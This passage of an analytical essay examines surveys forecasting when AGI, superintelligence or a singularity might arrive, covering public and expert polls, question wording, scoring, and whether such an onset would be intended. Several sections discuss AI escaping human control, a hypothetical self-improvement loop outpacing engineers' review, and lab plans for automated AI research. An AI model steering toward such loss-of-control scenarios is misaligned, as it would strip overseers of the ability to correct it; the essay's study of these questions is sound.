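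Etzioni's format also did not capture the uncertainty that AI Impacts recorded. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have chosen a later date, since that was more likely. But his poll let people answer "never", and 20 of the 80 did. AI Impacts' method would have assigned those fellows a curve that eventually climbs to 100%. Despite Etzioni's title, neither poll measured danger, because a person can expect superintelligence late and still consider it a threat.

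The answers to Etzioni's question are no more informative about intention than those AI Impacts collected. His word "achieve" suggests a deliberate goal, but fellows who expected an accident had the same four options to choose from.

### A poll that dated the loop itself

AI Impacts asks about a feedback loop that starts once machines can do nearly all research. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews instead asked 103 researchers when AI would begin to improve itself. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the question was about a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. About 26% thought this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% chose "never".

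Far fewer, about 6%, thought that superintelligence already existed, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have believed that the loop had begun before any machine was far better than the best humans. One might infer the opposite order from AI Impacts' questions, in which HLMI comes first and the acceleration follows.

The sample is small, and "helps to create" is broad enough that it could include an AI system that writes code for its successor under close supervision. Unlike the AI Impacts survey, the poll had no question about whether the loop would make progress ten times faster. Someone can think that AI has begun to improve itself and still expect no explosion.

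## What the general public expects

Surveys of the general public are designed to cover a cross-section of the population, so unlike in reader polls, the answers don't come only from people who already care about AI. But most respondents have hardly thought about when machines will surpass humans, so the form of the question can strongly affect their answers. Most of these surveys also use a stand-in for the word "singularity".

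### Two thousand Americans in 2018

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based at Oxford. They published the results in 2019, with the forecasts in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. They told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human. The definition included asking the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent would ask, but excluded tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury.

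Respondents then gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years.

| By | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Median among those with a computing or engineering degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 70% | 50% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 88% | 70% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 97% | 73% |

These figures are probably less precise than they look. For a question about global risks in the same survey, respondents chose between seven bands of probability, and GovAI's *Appendix B* lists the single number used to represent each band. The 40% to 60% band became 50%, and the 60% to 80% band became 70%. Ten of the twelve percentages in the table are within a point of one of those seven numbers, so the HLMI question probably used the same bands. If so, the 54% means little more than "about even". Some people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and anyone who did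 so for 2028 had to answer at least 50% for 2038 and 2068.

Zhang and Dafoe used AI Impacts' method of averaging fitted curves to combine the answers, and the average probability reached 50% in 2026. No respondent named that year or gave a probability for it.

### What it would take to score the 2026 date

A 50% chance of HLMI by 2026 leaves a 50% chance that it comes later or never, so neither outcome would confirm or refute the forecast.

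Scoring the prediction requires deciding whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, and the definition leaves room for dispute. A chatbot can ask a traveller sensible questions, but "almost all" economically relevant tasks would seem to include laying bricks and changing a patient's bandages. A judge who counts only desk work could reach a different verdict from one who also counts physical work. The judge would also have to compare machines with the median human of 2018 on the work of 2018, even if jobs have since changed.

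A natural time to first check the forecasts is 2028, because respondents gave a probability for that year. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast for 2028 | Score if HLMI exists | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (median respondent) | 0.21 | 0.29 |
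| 15% (a hypothetical sceptic) | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The median respondent will do about as well as a coin toss whatever happens. The median forecast for 2068 is much more confident, at 88%, and will score a very poor 0.77 if HLMI doesn't exist by then.

### The AIMS survey of 2023

Five years after Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, asked Americans for dates instead of probabilities. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the questions, which were in a supplement to the institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute surveyed 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 and weighted their answers to match the census.

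Respondents guessed how many years it would take until "the first artificial general intelligence will be created", and did the same for human-level AI and artificial superintelligence. The median guesses were two years for AGI (roughly 2025) and five years for each of the others (roughly 2028).

As researchers usually use the terms, AGI and human-level AI should arrive together, but the respondents put AGI three years earlier. Pauketat and colleagues had left all three terms undefined to learn how people responded to the words themselves. Some respondents may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that can help with many things, as ChatGPT already did. The two-year median can't be read as a forecast of AGI in the researchers' sense.

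Respondents could also answer that a milestone had already been reached or never would be. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an academic paper on the AIMS results, reports the answers for a fourth milestone, sentient AI, meaning AI that has positive and negative experiences. In 2023, 20% of respondents thought sentient AI already existed and 10% thought it never would. The rest gave a number of years, with a median of ten.

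The published median for sentient AI is five years because "already" answers count as zero years and "never" answers are left out. The table shows how this affects the median in a group of 100 people with the same shares of each answer.

| Answers counted | People | Position of the middle answer, counting from the earliest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future dates only | 70 | 55th | 10 years |
| "Already" and future dates | 90 | 45th | 5 years |
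| Everyone, with "never" as the latest answer | 100 | 50th | between 5 and 10 years |

The positions include the 20 people who said "already", even in the first row, where the median excludes them. Leaving out "never" therefore moved the median by less than five years, while counting "already" as zero moved it by five. The published medians for AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence follow the same rule, so people who expected those milestones in the future must typically have given later dates than the medians suggest.

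The median forecast depends partly on whether people who answer "already" mean it. AI Impacts found three American surveys in which 6%, 10% and 22% agreed that AI was already smarter than humans. It suggested that surveys on AI may attract an unusually large share of careless or joking answers. If the 20% who answered "already" in the AIMS survey were all careless or joking, leaving them out would give a median of ten years or more for sentient AI.

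The date questions also had no option for people who were unsure. When AIMS respondents could say "not sure" about whether AI could ever be sentient, 38% did, and 24% said it could never be. Many of the respondents whose answers produced the 10% figure for "never" and the five-year median must have been guessing, as they were invited to do in the question.

### Later AIMS waves

The Sentience Institute repeated the main AIMS survey in November and December 2024 with two samples, one of 1,099 people from Ipsos and other survey panels and one of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, although the researchers had chosen Prolific's "representative sample" option.

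In the panel sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% in the Prolific sample. Of the Prolific participants, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the panel participants. But differences in demographics and in experience with AI did not reliably explain the gaps in attitudes. A median that counts "already" as zero years will therefore depend partly on which company supplies the respondents, even if both samples match the population's demographics.

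The institute ran another wave and another supplement in 2025. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions them but gives no predicted dates.

### Sweden, 2024

A Swedish survey found almost the opposite. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer online, then posted a paper version to those who hadn't replied after several reminders. Between June and October 2024 they received 1,026 completed forms, a response rate of 25.4%, which is higher than AI Impacts got from researchers in any of its surveys.

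Respondents first said whether AI "will lead to" or "will not lead to" each of six developments in the future. Only those who answered "will lead to" then chose a time period. Two of the developments resemble a singularity or one of its stand-ins: computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans, and superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control.

| When | All jobs as well as humans | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
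|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Will not happen | 71.6% | 66.1% |

The median answer to both questions is that it will never happen. If we leave out the people who gave that answer, the median for machines that can do all jobs falls between 11 and 15 years, or 2035 to 2039, and the median for uncontrollable superintelligence is about 15 years. Leaving out "never" makes a much larger difference here than in the American figures for sentient AI, where it changed the median by only a few years because only a tenth gave that answer.

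In a survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues, about four in five of the people who expected machines to do all jobs expected this within 20 years. Two thirds of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence expected it within the same period. These figures don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that respondents projected developments like AGI beyond 20 years. Respondents disagreed much more about whether these things would happen than about when.

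The superintelligence question asked whether AI will become both superintelligent and uncontrollable. Someone who expected superintelligent machines to remain under control had to answer "will not", so the 66% who gave that answer may include people who expected superintelligence. Even so, more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that can do every job. At least one in twenty respondents must have believed that AI would become superintelligent and uncontrollable without being able to do all human work. They may have been thinking of manual trades, or of jobs such as nursing in which people value a human being.

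The answers about superintelligence may also express a general worry. The researchers used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. In one group, which made up 42% of the sample, most people expected uncontrollable superintelligence, mass unemployment and damage to democracy. In the largest group, which made up 47%, few people expected any of these, and 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence.

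### Why "never" was rare in America and common in Sweden

The difference between 10% and 72% is too large to attribute to national character without further evidence. The surveys were a year apart, asked about different milestones, and used very different question formats.

AIMS respondents guessed "how many years from now" something would happen. This wording assumes that it will happen, so a doubtful person has to reject the premise to answer "never". Respondents to the Swedish survey first had to decide whether the development would happen at all. Someone who gave it a 40% chance would sensibly choose "will not", and the researchers then counted that person under "never". The same person might have written "20 years" in AIMS.

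Neither form recorded how sure people were or offered a "don't know" option. Zhang and Dafoe's probability questions are better in this respect, because a person who gives HLMI a 40% chance can say so.

### The Live Science poll: what readers want

In September 2025 the science news site Live Science asked its readers in a poll whether AI should be allowed to reach the "singularity", which it described as the point at which AI becomes superintelligent, can improve itself repeatedly and escapes human control. *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports the results.

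At the time of the report, 1,787 readers had answered. Of these, 46% wanted to stop AI development now, 30% wanted to delay it until safeguards exist, and 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. A further 5% said it didn't matter because we would never reach the singularity.

Only that 5% figure concerns what readers expected, and it does not measure how many doubted the singularity, because a doubter who also disliked AI could choose "stop now" instead. The other answers do not imply a date, since a person may want to stop AI whether they expect the singularity in two years or two hundred.

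The headline's other claim, that readers believe it is too late to stop AI, comes from the comments below the poll, where a few people wrote that the technology was already out of control or that an international arms race would keep it going. The poll had no such option, and three quarters of respondents chose to stop or delay AI development.

Other surveys measured support for advanced AI separately from expectations about when it would arrive. In 2018, 31% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents supported developing high-level machine intelligence and 27% opposed it, though the median respondent gave it a better than even chance of arriving within 20 years. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 63% of respondents to the AIMS supplement supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans. The median guess in the same survey was that superintelligence would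 arrive in five years.

### Do lay people expect it sooner than experts?

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that the public expects HLMI much sooner than researchers do. The same averaging method gives a predicted date of 2026 for their sample and 2061 for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016. The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed also expected HLMI later than the public did, giving it a 50% chance by 2040.

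Part of this gap could come from differing definitions, since the researchers' definition of HLMI is harder to meet. Zhang and Dafoe considered this explanation but rejected it for two weak reasons.

They thought a difference in definitions could not explain a 35-year gap. But in that 2016 survey, the researchers' own dates for tasks and occupations were 75 years apart.

They also cited a pilot survey from July 2017, in which Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave a median probability of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037. They said the pilot used the expert survey's definition, but the wording they printed requires only that computers operate "with the intelligence of an average human being". This is at least as easy to satisfy as their own definition, so the pilot doesn't show what the public would say about the experts' harder one.

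The form of the question, however, probably made the gap between the public and researchers look smaller. Zhang and Dafoe asked only about fixed years, the form that draws later dates from researchers, while AI Impacts' figure of 2061 averages answers to both forms. If the public reacts to the two forms as researchers do, a fairer comparison using only the researchers who were asked about fixed years would show a wider gap.

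A 2018 study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh allows a better comparison because he surveyed both AI experts and non-experts. Zhang and Dafoe report that the median expert in that study gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people. The study is still the best evidence that lay people expect HLMI sooner, and it suggests a gap of about two decades.

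The table sets these comparisons beside those for the later surveys.

| Public | Experts | Public's middle date | Experts' 50% date | How close the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh's readers | Walsh's experts | 2039 | 2061 | One study covering both groups |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | AI Impacts, 2016 | 2026 | 2061 | Easier milestone for the public |
| AIMS, 2023: human-level AI | AI Impacts, 2023: every task | 2028 | 2047 | No definition for the public |
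| Sweden, 2024: all jobs | AI Impacts, December 2024: every occupation | never | 2098 | Similar milestone, slightly easier for the public |

The public's dates in the AIMS survey were earlier than those of the 2023 expert survey and Metaculus, whose users then expected AGI in 2032. This comparison is the weakest because nobody knows what AIMS respondents meant by "human-level AI", a reservation the Sentience Institute made itself when it reported the difference.

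The Swedish comparison contradicts the usual claim. Fors Connolly and colleagues pointed out that their question about jobs closely resembles AI Impacts' question about occupations, and that this wording makes experts much more cautious too. The Swedish milestone is somewhat easier because machines need only do the jobs as well as humans, not more cheaply. That should have made the public's dates earlier, yet fewer than three in ten respondents expected machines ever to reach the milestone.

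Some of the difference between the two groups comes from the yes-or-no question, which counts everyone who puts the chance below 50% as "never". AI Impacts' fitted curves have the opposite effect because they don't allow for "never". A surveyor would have to ask both groups the same question in the same form to find out how much of the difference is real.

In both the American and Swedish surveys, people who knew more about the subject were slightly more cautious, but the effect is far too small to explain a gap of two decades or more between the public and researchers. In 2018, Americans with a computing or engineering degree put the chance of HLMI by 2028 at 48% on average, compared with 55% for everyone else. Among the Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to give later dates, but the correlation was only 0.14, so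 self-rated knowledge accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ranking of dates.

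## Intended and unintended onset compared

None of the polls from IEET's to the Swedish one asked directly whether somebody would bring about the singularity on purpose. Such a question is hard to write because people could intend to build the machine, to start the loop of self-improvement, or to cause the social break that follows.

### The machine, the loop and the break

People can intend three different things: to build a very capable AI, to have AI systems improve AI systems over successive generations, or to bring about the singularity itself.

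In one hypothetical case, a software firm builds an AI system to speed up its own research. The board funds the system to get next year's product out sooner. The system suggests a better way to train its successor, an engineer tests the suggestion, and it works. The successor makes better suggestions. Two years later, the engineers are approving changes they barely have time to read, rival firms have copied the method, and technology is changing faster than any government can follow.

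The firm built the machine on purpose, but nobody wanted the break. The improvement loop is harder to classify as intended or unintended, because the engineers knowingly accepted every improvement but nobody decided to start a runaway process.

Suppose a surveyor asks Ruth, Omar and Inge, who all know this, whether the onset was intended. Ruth ticks "intended" because she is thinking of the machine, and Inge ticks "unintended" because she is thinking of the break. Omar is thinking of the loop and could defend either answer. The surveyor will report that they disagree, even though they agree on all the facts.

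Each of the three things can be intended or not, which gives eight combinations. In two of these, the people responsible intended all three things or none of them, so respondents will give the same answer whichever thing they have in mind. In the other six, the answer depends on how the respondent reads the question. For example, a team might stumble on a very capable AI while building something else, and then deliberately set it to improve itself.

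"Intended" is ambiguous in two more ways. First, a company's founder may hope for a singularity while its engineers only want a better product, so a respondent has to decide whose intention counts. Second, people can foresee a result without aiming at it. Neither "intended" nor "accidental" describes the outcome well if a firm expects its AI to overturn society, regrets this, and goes ahead anyway.

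### What the earlier questions can show

The surveys included no direct question about intention, so they offer only indirect evidence. A write-in comment shows only that the idea occurred to that respondent. The technical route respondents predicted shows what they expected engineers to build, but not why engineers would build it.

| Survey | Question or answer | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
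| Treder, 2009 | A singularity is certain before mid-century | Date only |
| KDnuggets, 2009 | It will happen and "we can't control it" | Control, not intention |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Type of organisation that builds HLMI first | Kind of developer, intention open |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | "Accidentally produced from a narrow AI project" | Written-in remark |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Research approaches that contribute most | Technical route, intention open |
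| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AGI could come about more or less by accident | Written-in remark |
| Emerj, published 2019 | Five routes, from intelligence creep to brain emulation | Technical route, intention open |
| Emerj, published 2019 | "Some unintended AI 'waking up'" | Written-in remark |
| AI Impacts, 2016–2023 | Whether an argument for an intelligence explosion is correct | Mechanism, intention open |

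The three written-in remarks come from surveys with 237 replies in total, and the one in Emerj's survey mentions an accident only to reject it. Nobody asked the other respondents whether they expected an accident, so we can't conclude that about one in a hundred did.

An onset can be intended without being controlled. For example, two governments in an arms race might each work deliberately towards a superhuman machine even though neither can control the race.

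### The Pew and Elon canvass of 2006

Among surveys of this period, the one reported in *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) came closest to asking all its respondents about an unplanned onset. The Pew Internet & American Life Project, part of an American polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina asked internet specialists to agree or disagree with seven scenarios for 2020.

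The third scenario, titled "Autonomous technology is a problem", predicted that by 2020 "intelligent agents and distributed control" would cut people out of some key activities, such as surveillance, security and tracking. (Intelligent agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and distributed control spreads decisions over a network.) Human input would disappear so completely that "technology beyond our control" would create dangers and dependencies that people would not recognise "until it is impossible to reverse them". The final sentence put the world on a "J-curve" of continually accelerating change.

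Nobody plans this outcome, since people can hardly intend dangers they have not recognised. But it is not quite a singularity, because it does not require a machine more intelligent than humans.

Of the 742 respondents, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% gave no answer. Anderson and Rainie started with about 200 experts named in documents from the early 1990s, asked them to invite colleagues, and added members of internet organisations. More than half had been online before 1993. In the Pew Research Center's breakdown of respondents' main interests, 19% called themselves research scientists, 12% entrepreneurs or business leaders, and 11% technology developers or administrators. They knew a lot about networks, but not necessarily about AI. The sample was not random, so Anderson and Rainie gave no margin of error.

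According to the Pew Research Center's chapter on the scenario, those who disagreed included many engineers and computer scientists. They generally argued that the people who design a system can control it. Fred Baker, the chairman of the Internet Society, wrote that no computer would be completely out of control until it could stop people from pulling its plug. Pekka Nikander of Ericsson's research arm thought no technical change was irreversible while humans controlled the police and other armed forces, though he allowed that the reversal might take the form of a social and economic collapse.

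Robert Kraut, who studied how people use computers, pointed out that automating the work of telephone operators had not led to dangers and dependencies. Later, in Emerj's survey, Kornai drew the opposite lesson from the same example.

Those who agreed often argued that systems were becoming more complex while people supervised them less. The writer Howard Rheingold said power grids were already too complex to control predictably at all times. Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union thought people were installing networks faster than they were learning how failures spread through them. Elle Tracy, a consultant, blamed programmers who were so proud of their code that they neglected testing. Henry Potts of University College London noted that the standard decision-making software used by stock-market traders had already caused effects nobody planned or wanted.

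These are all ways deliberate work could have an unintended result. One unsigned comment in Elon University's *The 2006 Survey* describes something close to Good's loop. Its writer expected technology to be "developing itself" by 2020, perhaps faster than humans could, because everyone was seeking a technological edge. But the writer also expected that people would still be able to unplug the systems and would eventually fix the problems at great cost.

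Few respondents mentioned a singularity, and most of those who did thought it would come long after 2020, if ever. Paul Saffo, director of the Institute for the Future, feared that machines would become intelligent after 2020, evolve rapidly and end up treating people as pets.

### Why agreement mixed several claims

Respondents could give only one answer to at least four claims: automation removes people from key activities, people lose control of the technology and it creates dangers, nobody notices until it is too late, and change keeps accelerating. All of this had to be true by 2020. If the four claims were independent, someone who gave each an 80% chance would give the whole scenario only a 41% chance, and could reasonably disagree with it despite thinking each part likely.

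The organisers deliberately put several ideas into each scenario to provoke discussion. Anderson and Rainie wrote that the final answer was often a qualified "agree" or "disagree". Elon University considered the written comments the most valuable result.

The comments show that respondents' views are hard to infer from the boxes they ticked. One unsigned respondent disagreed "only" with the claim that the dangers would be impossible to reverse. Another agreed with the principles but rejected the same claim. The two held nearly the same view but seem to have ticked different boxes. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, argued that humans always have control but often choose to give it up, and added that she could also say she agreed.

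Dates caused more confusion. Some respondents accepted the trend but expected it to take until about 2030, or 40 to 50 years. Others thought it had already happened. Arent Greve, a professor in Norway, expected a milder version and put the chance of such systems at about 30%, which the form couldn't record.

Some of the people who rejected the scenario still worried about deliberate harm. One anonymous respondent expected large corporations and governments to keep firm control of the technology and answer to nobody. So the 54% includes people who expected no serious problem, people who expected one later, and people who expected somebody to cause one on purpose.

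For the same reason, Elon University overstated the result when it reported that 54% said the technology "will not move beyond human control by 2020". A respondent could expect a temporary loss of control and still disagree because they expected people to regain it later.

When 2020 came, *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) checked eight of the predictions from the early canvasses, but not the one about autonomous technology. That one would have been hard to score, because if people recognise a danger only when it is too late, finding no such danger in December 2020 does not refute the prediction.

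Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), a later canvass by the same two organisations, reports that experts were split over how much control people will keep over essential decisions as AI spreads. The question was again about control, which people can lose by deciding to hand it over, as Estabrook's comment illustrates.

### What laboratories now say they intend

When Müller and Bostrom ran their poll, Dietterich doubted that anyone would set out to build such a machine. Companies have since announced goals much closer to that. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company wanted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. The news site The Information called AI that does research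 to improve itself a long-standing "holy grail" for such companies, but the livestream added a public commitment with dates.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached the first target. Its "intern" carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028 and wants it to advance AI research under human supervision, "enabling iterative improvements".

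That makes explicit the intention to start a loop, at least a supervised one. If OpenAI succeeds and its systems then improve their successors, the loop will not be an accident. But the company also wrote that its reasons for automating research do not make rapid recursive self-improvement "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. If a supervised loop became rapid and unsupervised, it would go beyond the stated plan.

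OpenAI's reasons for automating research include cheaper intelligence for everyone, progress on making AI systems safe, and better defences against dangerous ones. It hopes for large effects on society, but says any decision to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. A singularity in the sense of change beyond human control would therefore go against its declared aims, although its work might still cause one. Published aims are imperfect evidence of what people inside a company want, and other laboratories may have different aims.

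OpenAI's figures also suggest that a loop may have no clear starting point. Before June 2026, its research staff worked more hours in total than their coding agents ran. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Yet people were still doing nearly all the high-level planning, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers adopted the agents task by task, as at the imaginary software firm, so any date for the start of the loop depends partly on how the start is defined.

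A decision to slow one project also doesn't necessarily slow the others. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for training experiments on those models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but growth in experiments on other models offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI thinks researchers probably moved to work that the restrictions didn't cover, so the total could stay nearly the same without anyone intending it.

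### Is the two-way division worth keeping?

The distinction between intended and unintended onset has practical uses. A government worried about a deliberate project could concentrate on the few organisations able to attempt one. If it feared an accident, it would also have to watch projects whose developers have no interest in a singularity. Some cases are clear, such as a group that openly wants a singularity and builds a machine to start it. People also understand the two words without long definitions, so the survey question can be short, which leaves room for others.

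However, a choice between only "intended" and "unintended" works worst for the case that OpenAI's plans have made most concrete, in which a company intends to build AGI and run a supervised self-improvement loop but does not intend a singularity. Respondents could then defend either answer. A large majority for "intended" might mean only that respondents had heard of companies trying to build AGI, which nobody disputes. The two options also leave no place for a result that developers foresaw and accepted without wanting it.

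These objections count against applying the division to "the singularity" as a whole. They have much less force if respondents apply it separately to the machine, the loop and the break. A surveyor could ask:

> Suppose AI one day makes technological change too fast for people to predict or control. Think of the people or organisations that did most to cause this. Which answer best describes their attitude to each of the following?
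>
> 1. Building a very capable AI system
> 2. Having AI systems do most of the work of improving AI systems
> 3. Making technological change too fast for people to predict or control
>
> The possible answers for each are "they were trying to do this", "they expected it but were not trying to do it", "they did not expect it", "this did not happen" and "don't know".

Ruth and Inge would now agree that the imaginary firm was trying to build the machine but was not trying to cause the break. Omar might still be unsure about the loop, but his doubt would affect only his answer on the second line, where the surveyor could see it. Respondents can choose "This did not happen" if they expect AI to spread through the economy without a loop, or if they expect humans to merge with their machines.

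Like LessWrong's 2012 question, this one assumes that a singularity happens, so the surveyor should also ask how likely that is. Researchers who are used to giving probabilities could divide 100% among the answers on each line instead of choosing one. The surveyor could also give a random half of the sample the plain two-way question. Comparing the halves would help show which of the three things people usually mean when they call a singularity intended.

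## Why the answers are weak as forecasts

Clearer questions would show what respondents mean by "intended" but would not make anyone better at predicting a date. Wording explains part of the spread, since AI Impacts got dates 17 years apart by asking the same question in two forms. The published date also depends on who answers and which years the questionnaire offers, and people may not be able to foresee an invention that nobody yet knows how to make.

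### Who answers

People who care about a question are more likely to answer it, and this self-selection moves the median towards what they expect. According to AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*, experts' dates may be too early because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and because early dates probably get published more easily than late ones. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports that surveys produce medians roughly a decade later than voluntary public statements do. Surveys reach some people who would never have announced a date, but they still miss those who ignore the invitation.

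Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, collected public predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) gives Armstrong's later breakdown by group of predictor.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
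|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to name a date 10 to 25 years ahead, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. A poll at an AGI conference should therefore produce earlier dates than one at a general AI conference, even if everyone in the room answers.

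The mix of respondents can also change the apparent opinion of a whole profession. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses from academics, engineers and AI safety researchers. They rated the statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers averaged 1.86 and the academics 3.18. The overall average was 2.98, almost neutral, because the sample had 73 academics and only 10 safety researchers. Equal numbers of these two groups would have averaged about 2.5, on the side of disagreement with the statement. The ratings are only a rough guide to expected dates, because they also reflect how much respondents worry about AGI.

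Self-selection can also make the predicted date later. AI Impacts probably reaches too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who may expect HLMI sooner than academics do. Nobody knows how large either effect is, or how many years to add to or subtract from a median to correct for them.

The best defence of the surveys is that a stable bias distorts comparisons over time less than it distorts the dates themselves. If the same kinds of people answered the AI Impacts surveys in 2022 and 2023, the thirteen-year drop between the two dates could reflect a real change in opinion even if both dates are wrong.

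### Gaps in the answer menu

In 2023 the futurist David Wood asked respondents to Transpolitica's survey *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* by what date AGI would be 50% likely to exist. They could answer that it was already here, choose 3, 7, 15, 30 or 50 years, or choose "beyond 2200", "beyond 2300" or never. No option covered the years between 2073 and 2200, so someone who expected AGI in 2110 had to give an answer 37 years too early or at least 90 years too late.

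Many people may expect a date in that gap. In a 2011 survey, LessWrong's readers could type any year for the singularity, and their median was 2080, with an upper quartile of 2150. About a quarter of them therefore named a date between those two years, for which Wood's form had no option. If a similar group had used his form, the median could have been "50 years" or "beyond 2200", depending on whether that quarter rounded down or up.

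Respondents also disagreed with Wood's definition of AGI, which was a system that matches humans in every domain that interests them and is at least as good as they are at working out how to improve the system. That is close to the starting point of Good's loop. One respondent wanted the definition to require all the cognitive abilities of an adult human, and another wanted it to require the ability to solve any task better than any human. If they answered by their own definitions, they were predicting dates for different kinds of machine.

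Wood stated prominently that he was not running an opinion poll, which is a good reply to these criticisms. He used the Delphi method, in which participants answer, read one another's comments and then revise their answers over several rounds. He wanted the comments, and some are far more informative than a ticked box. One respondent saw a roughly 50% chance of AI that automates 99.9% of white-collar tasks within five years, and thought such a system could feasibly develop into AGI within three more. Another suggested also asking for the 20% and 80% dates, to show how unsure people were.

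Wood publicised an open invitation to everyone who believed they had good insights, so the totals represent only the people who responded. After the first round, their answers were also not independent. Agreement in a later round may show that a few people argued well, which is useful to know but different from many people reaching the same date separately.

### Predictions that have expired

Some old answers can now be checked. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence answered a 1972 poll that the AI pioneer Donald Michie later reported. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, roughly a third thought human-level intelligence would take 20 years, a third thought 50 years, and a third thought longer than that. No machine had reached human-level intelligence by 1992 or 2022, so about two thirds of the answers were too early. The rest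 were right, but their answer of more than 50 years gave no specific date.

The failure in 1992 may be less clear, because AI Impacts also reports that almost all the respondents expected the wait to exceed twenty years. That report is consistent with an even three-way split only if those who chose "20 years" meant at least that long. Little is known about how the poll worked, or even whether Michie ran it.

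Participants in the 2006 AI@50 conference gave much later dates, with 41% choosing "more than 50 years" and 41% "never". Nobody can check the first answer until after 2056. "Never" can't be confirmed at any date, because such a machine could still appear later. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the respondents were probably students and that they may have taken "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. Someone who thinks no computer can be conscious could answer "never" and still expect computers to do every job.

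In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the data that Armstrong and Sotala used, predictions from before and after 2000 seem to place human-level AI a similar number of years ahead. Only six predictions from before 1980 were probably sooner than the rest. This wider record doesn't support reading the two polls as a shift from confidence to pessimism. If each generation names a date about equally far ahead, the expected date gets later as time passes.

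Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These had been made about as far in advance as the newer predictions, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a hint that the newer ones suffer from the same errors. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because only fairly short-range predictions could have failed by 2012. Also, someone who predicts the event "in twenty years" every year will be right once, if it ever happens. Past failures are therefore a reason to doubt the latest prediction, but they don't prove it wrong.

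A stronger argument is that expertise in building AI need not make someone good at predicting when it will reach human level. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research into expert judgement, which finds that experts do well on repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. The first human-level AI is a single event, and a researcher who predicts its date may wait decades for feedback or never get any.

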